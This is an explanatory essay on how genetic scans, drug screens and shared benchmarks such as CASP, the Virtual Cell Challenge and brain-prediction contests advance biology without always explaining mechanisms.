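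A hit identifies a region of the genome but not a mechanism. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so those with the T probably share the neighbouring variants too, and those variants will pass the test even if they do nothing. About nine in ten hits lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. They probably change how active some gene is, but it may not be the nearest gene. In 2007 geneticists linked obesity to variants inside a gene called FTO, and many laboratories began to study what FTO does. Experiments in 2014 and 2015 suggested that the variants act largely on two other genes, the nearer of which is about half a million letters away.

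Researchers can run a GWAS without having a theory of the disease. In that respect, the method is more like screening chemicals than explaining how a disease works.

### Missing heritability and the omnigenic model

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies put the heritability of height at about 80 per cent. But the 40 or so variants that geneticists had found by 2008 accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Geneticists called the gap "missing heritability".

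Much of the missing heritability was in variants whose effects were too small to pass the threshold for statistical significance. In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues estimated that about 300,000 common variants together accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in height, without trying to determine which ones mattered. By 2022 a GWAS of 5.4 million people had identified about 12,000 variants that together accounted for 40 per cent of the variation among people of European ancestry, but much less in other groups. Rare variants explain some of the rest, and twin studies may have overestimated heritability.

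This greatly improved prediction, but a list of 12,000 variants explains little. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits*, proposed an "omnigenic" model to account for such long lists. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect a disease directly. But genes regulate one another in dense networks, so almost any gene active in the relevant cells has some small effect on the core genes. These peripheral genes are so numerous that their combined effect can exceed that of the core genes. For example, if 20 core genes each account for 1 per cent of a disease's heritability, and 10,000 peripheral genes each account for 0.008 per cent, the core genes account for 20 per cent in total and the peripheral genes for 80 per cent.

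Naomi Wray, Peter Visscher and other critics replied in 2018 that the model offered no clear way to tell which genes are core, and that common diseases may not have a small core. On either view, a larger GWAS will mostly add genes that are hard to connect to the disease. Some of them may still be good drug targets. For example, common variants near the gene for HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme that statins block, change people's cholesterol only slightly, but statins lower it a great deal.

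### Sickle cell disease: a scan, a mechanism and a screen

In sickle cell disease, a one-letter mutation makes adult haemoglobin clump. Red blood cells bend out of shape and block small vessels, which causes attacks of severe pain. Scientists identified the fault in the protein in the 1950s but had no way to repair it. Doctors had noticed that affected babies stay well while they have fetal haemoglobin, and that adults who continue to make it have milder disease. Raising fetal haemoglobin therefore looked promising, but nobody knew what switched it off after birth.

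| Year | Step | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Three teams link variants in the BCL11A gene to fetal haemoglobin | Genome-wide scans |
| 2008 | Researchers lower BCL11A in human red-cell precursors, and fetal haemoglobin rises | Testing a mechanism |
| 2011 | Researchers switch the gene off in the blood cells of mice with sickle cell disease and correct the disease | Testing a mechanism |
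| 2013 | Researchers find that the variants lie in an enhancer that red-cell precursors use and immune cells do not | Working out a mechanism |
| 2015 | Researchers cut the enhancer at hundreds of places to find the most effective cut | Screening |
| 2019–2023 | Patients receive the treatment, and British and American regulators approve it | Clinical trials |

The 2013 discovery was probably the step where understanding the mechanism mattered most. Immune cells and blood stem cells need BCL11A, so destroying the gene would have been dangerous. Breaking the enhancer lowers BCL11A in developing red cells but leaves it mostly intact in other cells.

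The treatment, Casgevy, uses CRISPR, a gene-cutting tool that scientists adapted from a bacterial defence system in 2012. Doctors remove some of a patient's blood stem cells, and a laboratory cuts the enhancer in those cells. The patient then has chemotherapy to make room in the bone marrow before getting the cells back. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The US list price is $2.2 million.

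### Cystic fibrosis: a known target and a very large screen

In 1989 a team led by Lap-Chee Tsui, Francis Collins and John Riordan found the gene for cystic fibrosis. The gene codes for a channel that lets chloride out of cells. Without a working channel, thick mucus builds up in the lungs and patients get repeated infections. The obvious treatment was to give patients a working copy of the gene, and trials began in 1993. But lungs have evolved to keep foreign particles out, and the early trials produced no lasting benefit.

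The successful drugs came from a less elegant approach. From the late 1990s the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, paid Aurora Biosciences (later part of the drug company Vertex) to search for chemicals that made the faulty channel work. Robots added chemicals to cells that carried the mutated gene and a voltage-sensitive dye. If a chemical helped chloride flow through the channel, the cell's voltage changed, which changed the dye's glow. One screen tested 228,000 compounds. Chemists then repeatedly modified the best ones to make them stronger and safer.

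Ivacaftor, approved in 2012, came out of that screen. It helps open channels that reach the cell's surface but stay shut, so at first it was useful for only about 4 per cent of patients. In most patients, the channel folds wrongly and the cell destroys it before it reaches the surface. Further screening and chemistry produced drugs that help it fold. In 2019 American regulators approved Trikafta, which combines two of these drugs with ivacaftor and suits about 90 per cent of patients. In its main trial, lung function was about 14 percentage points higher with Trikafta than with a placebo.

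Researchers needed the gene to build the test cells, and they had to know how the mutations differ to see that most patients required two kinds of drug. But they could find a successful molecule without knowing how it worked, and detailed images of where ivacaftor attaches to the channel appeared only seven years after its approval.

### Huntington's disease: a known cause and no approved treatment for it

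Finding the cause of a disease does not guarantee a treatment, even when the cause is a mutation in a single gene. Everyone with Huntington's disease has the same kind of mutation in the same gene, which scientists identified in 1993. The letters CAG repeat too many times, so cells make an overlong version of a protein called huntingtin. Neurons gradually die, and patients lose control of their movements, thinking and mood. Doctors have drugs for some of the symptoms, but as of December 2026 regulators had not approved any drug that slows the disease.

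The main strategy is to lower the amount of huntingtin. Roche's tominersen does this by attaching to the RNA copies of the gene. Roche stopped a large trial in 2021 because the drug did not seem to be helping patients, then tested it again in a more selected group. It dropped tominersen in July 2026. *Roche scraps two Ionis-partnered Huntington's drugs* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the drug missed its goal in the second trial despite a significant effect on biological signs of the disease. Roche dropped another Huntington's drug at the same time because animal tests showed that repeated doses were unsafe.

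HDBuzz, a news site where scientists explain Huntington's research, reports in *August 2026* (2026) that both drugs acted on their intended target. The biological signs were a proxy for slowing the disease, and in this case improving them was not enough. Researchers still don't know which forms of huntingtin do the most damage, which brain regions a drug has to reach, how far it should lower the protein, or how early treatment has to start. They know that the mutation causes the disease, but they don't understand most of how it kills neurons.

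The most advanced candidate is now uniQure's AMT-130. Surgeons inject a harmless virus into the brain once, and the virus delivers genetic material that keeps cells from making huntingtin. The table gives the results uniQure (2026) announced in September for high-dose patients. The score combines movement, thinking and everyday functioning, and it falls as a patient gets worse.

| Time since surgery | Patients | Change in score, treated | Change in score, comparison group | Slowing | p-value |
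|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 15 | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 |
| 48 months | 12 | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |

The result at 48 months is not statistically significant. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 14 per cent of the time. The comparison is also weaker than in an ordinary trial. Some patients had sham surgery at first, but many could get the real treatment after a year, as HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* explains. The company therefore compared the treated patients with similar people from a separate study that follows patients without treating them.

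By 48 months, 53 per cent of the data for that comparison group were missing. uniQure found that people who dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who stayed, so the remaining group may make the drug look less effective than it is. This explanation is plausible, but the company offered it after seeing a disappointing result. With an older version of the comparison group, the estimated slowing was 54 per cent and the p-value 0.041, so statistical significance depends on the choice of comparison group.

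The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seemed to want more data in March 2026, but in June it agreed that the three-year results could support an application. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) connects the reversal with the departure of two senior officials. The FDA expects to decide by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. A further trial of about 200 people will compare the therapy with standard care over three years. If the comparison group has no sham surgery, everyone in the trial will know who got the therapy, which could affect how patients and doctors rate everyday functioning.

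Other companies are testing different answers to the open questions. Alnylam's brezosiran targets a short form of huntingtin as well as the full protein. HDBuzz's *EHDN 2026 Part 2* reports that it has lowered overlong huntingtin in spinal fluid by up to about 64 per cent. A large trial should start in 2027. Given tominersen's results, though, a fall in huntingtin is not good evidence that patients will benefit.

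In 2015, researchers scanned the genomes of about 4,000 patients for variants linked to earlier or later onset of the disease. This GWAS implicated DNA repair genes, which suggested a treatment target that the original gene discovery had not. DNA repair proteins can lengthen the CAG repeat in vulnerable neurons during a patient's life, so some researchers are now trying to slow that growth.

### The lag from gene to therapy

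The first approved therapy based on BCL11A came 16 years after the gene was first linked to sickle cell disease. For cystic fibrosis, it took 23 years to get from the gene to ivacaftor and 30 to get to a combination that suited most patients. The Huntington's gene was found 33 years ago and has not yet led to an approved treatment. These lags depend heavily on the starting point, and the one for sickle cell disease would be more than 60 years counting from the discovery of the faulty protein.

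These lags are not unusual. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on drug programmes that began because of genetic evidence. On average, 13 years passed between the genetic discovery and the first trial, and 21 between the discovery and approval. The 21-year average excludes programmes still awaiting approval, such as those for Huntington's, so a new discovery may well take longer to yield a drug, if it yields one at all.

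### Does genetic evidence make a drug more likely to succeed?

Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, so even a modest improvement in choosing targets would be valuable. Minikel and colleagues estimated the improvement from genetic evidence. They took 29,476 pairs of a target gene and a disease that had been added to a database of drug programmes since 2000, and compared them with databases that link genes to diseases and traits using GWAS and research on single-gene disorders. They counted a pair as genetically supported if the gene was linked to the pair's disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3 per cent.

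The researchers then compared success rates from the first trial in people to the market:

relative success = success rate with genetic support ÷ success rate without it

If 20 of 100 supported programmes and 77 of 1,000 unsupported ones reached the market, the success rates would be 20 and 7.7 per cent, and the relative success would be 2.6. Minikel and colleagues found the same relative success in the real data. The advantage was largest in the middle and late stages of testing, when trials begin to show whether a drug works. The size of a variant's effect on the disease made no detectable difference, which fits the example of statins.

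Confidence about which gene was responsible did matter. For single-gene disorders, where the gene is usually clear, the relative success was 3.7. A separate analysis, *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies*, found a similar pattern. Targets were 2.84 times as likely to have an approved drug if the evidence included a probably harmful change in the protein itself, but only 1.57 times as likely if a GWAS hit coincided with a variant that affects molecules such as RNA.

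The main weakness is that researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises this objection to earlier versions of the estimate and concludes that the benefit of choosing targets by genetics in advance remains unclear. A successful drug draws attention to its target gene, so geneticists may be more likely to credit that gene when a hit lies near several genes. Diseases with plenty of genetic data may also be easier to treat for other reasons.

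However, the timing makes one bias less likely, because developers who did not know about the genetic evidence could not have given the supported programmes more money or better staff because of it. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) also tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that it did for single-gene disorders. Genetic support therefore probably helps, but the overall estimate of 2.6 may be too high for a company choosing new targets from a GWAS.

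Another problem for such a company is that the figure covers only targets that someone had already thought worth testing in people. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues counted 19 genes from single-gene forms of the disease, four of which were targets of approved drugs. Among 217 genes known from GWAS before 2020, only one other gene was a target of an approved drug. Larger studies then added 645 genes, two of which were already targets of approved drugs. A GWAS hit is good evidence for a target that also looks promising for other reasons, but by itself it is a poor reason to start a drug programme.

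These studies measure the value of knowing which gene contributes to a disease. As Huntington's disease shows, this is much less than knowing how the gene does so.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Sickle cell patients had an effective drug, hydroxyurea, long before Casgevy. Chemists first made it in 1869, and doctors later used it against cancer. In the 1980s researchers tried it in sickle cell disease because they hoped it would raise fetal haemoglobin, and it did. A 1995 trial found that it cut the rate of painful crises by almost half. American regulators approved it for the disease in 1998, nine years before anyone connected BCL11A to fetal haemoglobin. Scientists still don't fully understand how hydroxyurea works. It is far cheaper than Casgevy, but patients have to keep taking it and many still have crises.

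Many treatments were used long before anyone knew how they worked. Surgeons began using ether as an anaesthetic in 1846, and scientists are still working out how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. These examples are a biased sample, though, because people remember aspirin better than the many remedies that did nothing or, like bloodletting, did harm. Testing on patients separated the good treatments from the bad ones.

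Two reviews of modern drugs tried to count more systematically and reached opposite conclusions. David Swinney and Jason Anthony looked at 50 small-molecule drugs with new mechanisms that American regulators approved between 1999 and 2008. They traced 28 to testing chemicals for useful effects on cells or animals, and only 17 to searching for ones that would act on a chosen target. In 2014 Jörg Eder and colleagues extended the period to 2013, included biological drugs such as antibodies, and traced 78 of 113 new drugs to a chosen target. They also defined screening without a target much more narrowly, and traced only eight drugs to it.

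Part of the disagreement is about how to classify drugs that needed both kinds of research. Ivacaftor came from testing hundreds of thousands of chemicals on living cells, which the researchers had chosen because of a gene that other scientists had spent years finding. The drug looks like a product of blind screening if that earlier work is left out.

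## Progress through shared benchmarks in protein and cell biology

The chemists who developed ivacaftor had a quick test for whether a new compound was better than the last one. In the common task method, a whole research field shares a test of this kind. A neutral organiser publishes training data, keeps separate test cases hidden and scores entries by a rule fixed in advance. Competitors don't have to explain why their methods work. Researchers used this approach to solve the decades-old problem of predicting the shapes of most single proteins. So far it has helped much less with predicting how cells respond when a gene changes.

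### From speech recognition to ImageNet

The shared-benchmark method came out of a funding crisis in speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, an influential engineer at Bell Labs, likened the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Funders were wary of such research for much of the next two decades. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, restarted it by changing how DARPA judged the work. He had the government's standards institute prepare shared sets of recordings, and measured success by scores on recognition tests. For one set, 630 people each read ten sentences aloud. Church and Hestness (2019) say in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of programme could have got funding in America at the time.

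The tests scored methods only on how well they worked. Frederick Jelinek, whose group at IBM relied on statistics from large amounts of speech and text, reportedly joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. But shared tests can also be useful to people with theories. In a lecture announced by the Simons Foundation, the linguist Mark Liberman argued that they let researchers compare scientific hypotheses with engineering algorithms and make it easier for newcomers to join a field.

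The statistician David Donoho considers the method the main unappreciated reason predictive modelling has succeeded. In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho (2017) also reports Liberman's observation that error rates tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through small improvements. If a system gets 40 per cent of words wrong and that rate falls by a tenth every year, it will still get about 24 per cent wrong after five years.

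Progress on a shared benchmark sometimes comes in a jump. ImageNet, a contest in recognising photographs, began in 2010 with about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. In 2012, with five guesses allowed per image, a neural network from the University of Toronto missed the right answer on 15 per cent of the test images, while the runner-up missed it on 26 per cent. Most computer vision researchers had paid little attention to neural networks before then, but nearly all were using them within a few years.

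### Blind tests of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are in the chain. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists wanted to predict it from the sequence of residues.

In 1994 John Moult and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out, or are about to, but have not published. Competitors receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the experimental structures. Competitors cannot tune their methods to the answers because nobody outside the experimenters' laboratories knows them.

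The main score, the global distance test or GDT, depends on how many residues a prediction puts close to their true positions. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and find the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of where they should be. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a protein are usually between one and two ångströms apart. The score is the average of the four percentages. If a prediction has 60 per cent of residues within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 92 within 4 and all of them within 8, then

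GDT = (60 + 80 + 92 + 100) ÷ 4 = 83

The choice of score affected which predictions ranked higher. Suppose a prediction places 90 of 100 residues exactly right but misplaces the last ten by 30 ångströms. Its GDT is 90. A more familiar measure, the square root of the average squared error, would be √(0.1 × 30²), or about 9.5 ångströms. By that measure, the prediction is worse than a useless one that misplaces every residue by 9 ångströms and has a GDT of zero.

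For about a decade, the best team's typical score on the hardest proteins stayed around 40 or below. In 2018, DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised that score to just under 60. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a redesigned neural network, reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Moult had informally considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

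### What AlphaFold needed and what it left unexplained

AlphaFold 2 depended on data that other scientists had spent decades collecting. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971, held about 170,000 structures by 2020. The archive roughly estimates that each structure would cost $100,000 to replace, which puts the total at about $17 billion. Biologists did these experiments because they wanted to understand particular proteins, and no sponsor of a prediction contest would have paid for the work.

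The network also used evolutionary data, which cheap DNA sequencing had made plentiful. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often has to be balanced by a mutation in the other. Suppose that in some species residue 12 has a positive charge and residue 60 a negative one, while in others the charges are reversed. The two residues probably attract each other and are neighbours in the folded protein, even though they are far apart in the chain. Biologists had worked out this principle long before AlphaFold. The network's accuracy drops considerably when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

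AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not show how the protein folds into it. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 residues could take three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, arrangements. Testing ten trillion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Biophysicists can partly explain how, but AlphaFold has not completed the explanation. The network also often gives only one shape for proteins that switch between several, and it can miss the effect of a single mutation that makes a protein unstable.

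A chemist who needs to know where a drug might attach to a protein may need only the protein's final shape, but a biologist studying a disease in which proteins misfold also needs to know how the protein folds into that shape.

### Predicting how a cell responds to a genetic change

Biologists would also like to predict what happens inside a cell when they turn a gene up or down. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, they use CRISPR tools to change the activity of chosen genes in many thousands of cells, then sequence the RNA in each cell to see how other genes respond. A model that could replace these experiments would let them test far more genes and cell types. Several groups hope to build such a model and have trained foundation models on data from millions of cells. Foundation models are large networks that learn from broad data before people adapt them to particular tasks.

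Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with some deliberately crude methods. For the first test they used leukaemia cells in which another team had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models could learn from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The crude method just added the two single effects:

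activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

If a third gene's activity is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale, and rises to 6 when A is turned up and to 5.5 when B is turned up, its predicted activity when both are turned up is 6 + 5.5 − 5 = 6.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method, which uses no data on pairs.

By definition, the sum of two genes' separate effects cannot predict cases in which their combined effect differs from that sum. But the deep learning models were no better at finding those cases than a method that always predicted no change from normal. They rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and those predictions were usually wrong.

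The researchers then tested how well the models predicted the effects of changing single genes that had not been changed in the training data. No deep learning model consistently made better predictions than the average response to all the genes changed in the training data. A simple linear model outperformed every other method after it was trained on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell. Data on how cells respond to changes were therefore more useful than a much larger atlas of undisturbed cells.

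Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but they asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that they ran the models badly. Other groups found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reported a simple method that beat the leading deep learning models. In *Systema*, a comparison across ten datasets, simple averages performed about as well as established models. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, cites newer comparisons with different scores in which foundation models do better, and describes the question as unresolved.

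Earlier papers had reported better results for the deep learning models partly because the models' developers chose the baselines. In one comparison, the linear model seems to have been set up to predict no change for any gene it had not been trained on. A neutral evaluator would have had no reason to choose such a weak baseline.

### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, started a contest in 2025 to provide a shared benchmark. The institute changed the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, measured about 300,000 cells, and kept some of the results hidden. More than 300 teams made final submissions.

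Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three scores. The first measured whether a prediction for a gene was closer to that gene's true effect than to the effects of other genes. The second measured whether the model correctly identified which genes became more or less active. The third was the average error across all genes. Almost every model did worse on average error than a simple baseline, but the rules did not penalise teams for this, so the leading teams largely ignored that score.

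This turned out to matter because teams could improve the first score by exaggerating their predictions. Suppose that silencing gene A raises the activity of two other genes by 4 and 2, while silencing gene B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. A model gets the directions for A right but predicts rises of only 1 and 0.5. The score adds up the differences to find the closest match:

| Prediction for A | Distance from A's true effect | Distance from B's true effect | Closest match |
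|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +0.5 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | B |
| Multiplied by ten: +10, +5 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 + 6 = 15 | A |

Multiplying the prediction by ten gives the right match and a better score, although it doubles the error. The average-error score should have discouraged this, but it no longer affected the ranking. One team published an analysis of the problem, and the team that came third openly scaled its predictions to raise its score.

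*Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (claudiachu99), a student's account, describes how a group of classmates who entered the challenge gave up on modelling biology and looked for ways to exploit the score for picking the right genes. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that some participants found that random data, suitably transformed, could outscore the top models. Arc Institute responds that tricks with scale were not enough to win, because teams still had to capture real biological signals. Arc also gave a separate $100,000 prize to the team that did best across seven scores. BioMap Research, which won the main prize, combined deep learning with simple statistics because deep learning alone did not reliably beat the statistics.

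The biotechnology company Turbine got a regression model near the top of the ranking. Its *How did we get a regression model to the top* argues that RNA is only a fingerprint of a cell's condition, so people should test these models on their intended uses, such as choosing a drug. That objection would still apply with better scores for RNA.

### Results in 2026

For its second contest, the institute replaced the three scores with six and made the task harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that competitors had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had seen only undisturbed cells. They could train on any data, including private data.

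Illumina (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, won the contest in November with help from its own Billion Cell Atlas. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives Illumina's score as 0.4399, against 0.3348 for FlowState, a team of two independent researchers. FlowState had no private experiments and no ready-made foundation model. It cleaned up and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. Since each team brought its own data, we can't tell from the contest how much of Illumina's lead came from a better method and how much from the atlas.

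The top five teams all started with measurements of the same genes in other cells and adjusted them for the new cells. This was usually possible because earlier screens of one leukaemia cell line covered 277 of the 300 test genes. The strategy was sensible, but it produced predictions that were too similar across cell lines. For the same gene, real responses in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.55, while the ten leading models in the validation round predicted similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. Changing one gene typically caused a clear change in 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, who advises the institute on AI, said that the models still add little to a direct measurement from another cell line.

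A model released on 1 December does better on this point. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, trained a language model on more than 564 million cells. CellGemma predicts how a response will differ from the average rather than the whole response, so it can't score well just by repeating what cells have in common. Variation between repeated experiments limits how well any model can score. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal, compared with 33 per cent for the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage.

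Wang and colleagues also tried CellGemma on a practical problem. CAR T cells, which are engineered immune cells, recognise a cancer by a protein on its surface, and some thyroid cancer cells have too little of that protein. The researchers used the model to search 15,000 compounds for ones that might increase it. In the laboratory, some of the compounds predicted to work did increase the protein and helped the CAR T cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. Turbine recommends this kind of test, and its result doesn't depend on how researchers score RNA.

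### Models that read DNA

Other models work directly from DNA. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA and predicts the kinds of biochemical activity that ENCODE catalogued, such as how much RNA a cell makes from each part. To study a variant, a researcher runs the model once with the usual letter and once with the variant, then compares the predictions. This could help geneticists find which variant is responsible in a region that a GWAS has identified.

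The first AlphaGenome had trouble distinguishing closely related cell types. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe a successor that was also trained on single-cell atlases and takes the cell type as an input. When set so that 90 per cent of the variants it picks out do change a gene's activity, it finds twice as many of these variants as earlier models. They have used it to score about seven million common variants.

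The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025. They trained it to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, using about nine trillion letters from across the tree of life. If a mutation makes a sequence much less probable under the model, evolution has probably tended to remove similar changes, so the mutation may be harmful. Evo 2 was more than 90 per cent accurate at separating harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

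AlphaGenome predicts biochemical activity, while Evo 2 detects signs of natural selection, a difference similar to the one behind the dispute over ENCODE's 80 per cent. A low probability from Evo 2 doesn't show which tissue a mutation affects or how. The BCL11A enhancer is poorly conserved across mammals, so a model like Evo 2 could easily miss it. Neither model's output explains how a variant causes disease, but both can help researchers choose which experiments to do first.

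### When a shared benchmark works

Proteins suited the common task method unusually well:

| What a benchmark needs | Protein structure | Cell responses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that experiments can settle | Most test proteins have one main shape | Repeated experiments often agree only modestly |
| Enough relevant training data | About 170,000 structures by 2020 | Experiments cover a small fraction of genes, drugs and types of cell |
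| Test cases that nobody can look up | New proteins every two years | New experiments for each contest |
| A score that rises only as predictions get closer to the goal | GDT rises as more residues are in the right place | Exaggeration raised one score in 2025 |
| A clear link between the score and a use | Chemists can use an accurate shape directly | RNA is an indirect sign of a cell's health |

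A benchmark also needs a simple baseline method for entrants to beat, and a penalty for failing to beat it. Without a baseline, a field can spend years improving models that do worse than simply predicting the average. Organisers can add a baseline or fix a flawed scoring method within a year, but they can't quickly supply decades of missing experiments. In AI safety, nobody can yet run the decisive experiment because the systems it would test don't exist.

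Two rounds are too few to conclude that shared benchmarks have failed in cell biology. CASP ran for 26 years before AlphaFold 2, and for much of that time an observer could reasonably have thought progress had stalled.

### Whether benchmarks narrow a field

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks helped AI progress quickly but left it with too few ideas. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their argument that benchmarks favour immediate, numerical and easily interpreted judgements and neglect other kinds of scientific progress. If researchers can publish in leading venues only by getting the top score, their safest choice is to make small improvements to a method that already works. Deep learning benefited because adding data and computing power reliably raises its scores. Several other approaches,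 including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, declined after about 2014.

Some of those approaches may have faded because they were worse at the tasks people cared about. Benchmarks can also help an unpopular idea, as ImageNet did for neural networks in 2012. In cell biology, benchmarks have curbed enthusiasm for foundation models by showing how well averages and linear models do. The narrowing that Koch and Peterson describe probably comes less from sharing a test than from giving nearly all the rewards to whoever scores highest on it.

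Their argument is harder to rebut for questions that no benchmark includes. A biophysicist who worked out the route by which a protein folds would gain nothing in CASP unless the discovery also improved predictions of the final shape. The contest could therefore succeed for decades without giving anyone a reason to work on Levinthal's problem.

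## Predicting and decoding the brain without explaining it

Neuroscientists use a version of the common task method. They train artificial neural networks to predict how a brain will respond to a picture or a film, then score the networks on responses they have kept hidden. Engineers go in the opposite direction, using recordings from a paralysed person's brain to work out what the person is trying to say. Both groups can succeed without explaining how the brain works.

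### Training and scoring a brain model

Experimenters show an animal or a person thousands of pictures, or hours of film, while they record the brain's responses. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes two ways to train a model on this data. In the task-driven approach, researchers take a network already trained for another task, such as recognising photographs. They run the same pictures through it and fit a weighted sum of its activations to each neuron's responses. In the data-driven approach, they train the whole network on the brain recordings. Either way, they test the model on new pictures by calculating the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

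Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a perfect model could expect with such noisy recordings, and researchers estimate it by showing some pictures more than once. Suppose 49 per cent of the variance in a neuron's responses comes from the picture and 51 per cent from noise. The responses to two viewings will then have a correlation of about 0.49. A perfect model would predict all of the picture's effect and none of the noise, so its correlation with the responses to a single viewing would be

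noise ceiling = √0.49 = 0.7

A model with a correlation of 0.42 has reached 60 per cent of the 0.7 ceiling, but it explains only 36 per cent (0.6 squared) of the predictable variance.

The ceiling also depends on how many viewings the researchers average. Averaging ten cuts the noise variance from 51 to 5.1 and raises the ceiling to √(49 ÷ 54.1), or about 0.95. Raw correlations from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. The calculation treats everything that changes between viewings as noise, including how alert the animal is, so a model that is given data on whether a mouse is running may predict some of this variation.

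### From Brain-Score to foundation models

In 2018 a group at MIT launched Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision networks by how well they predicted recordings from monkeys' visual areas and matched the choices of people and monkeys. Until then, networks that recognised objects better had generally predicted neural activity better too. The first Brain-Score results showed that this relationship had weakened among the most accurate networks, so researchers could no longer rely on progress in object recognition to produce better models of the brain.

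Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) took the data-driven approach in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They trained a model on more than 900 minutes of activity recorded from the visual cortex of eight mice watching clips of action films. The model needed little extra data to predict the responses of new mice, and it also worked on stimuli unlike the films, such as patterns of noise. It could also help predict a neuron's anatomical type. An April 2026 essay in The Transmitter explains that combining data from different animals works because groups of neurons produce collective patterns of activity that are similar across individuals.

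ZAPBench, which Google and its partners released in 2025, is a forecasting benchmark built on a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. A model is given a short stretch of activity and predicts roughly the next 30 seconds, and its score is its average error. The first entries did better than simple methods such as predicting the average, but left plenty of room for improvement. Researchers are also mapping the same fish's synapses, so they can later test whether knowing the wiring improves the forecasts.

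In the Algonauts 2025 contest, teams had to predict the brain responses of four people who had watched dozens of hours of television and films in a scanner, using the pictures, sound and dialogue. The scanner used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. *When Brain Models See Movies but Miss the Story* explains that the organisers ranked the models on films that were new to the models. The winner, Meta's TRIBE, had an average correlation of about 0.21 between predicted and measured responses, and the next three teams were within 0.01 of it.

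Meta released a successor, TRIBE v2, in March 2026. It draws on data from more than 700 volunteers, according to Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2*. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* gives its correlation on the cleanest dataset as about 0.4. That figure is for the average response of a group, and averaging removes much of the noise, so it does not mean that TRIBE v2 is twice as good as the first version. More impressively, the model predicts a new group's average response better than most individual members' responses do. When researchers repeated classic experiments on the model instead of on people, they recovered known brain regions for faces, places and written words.

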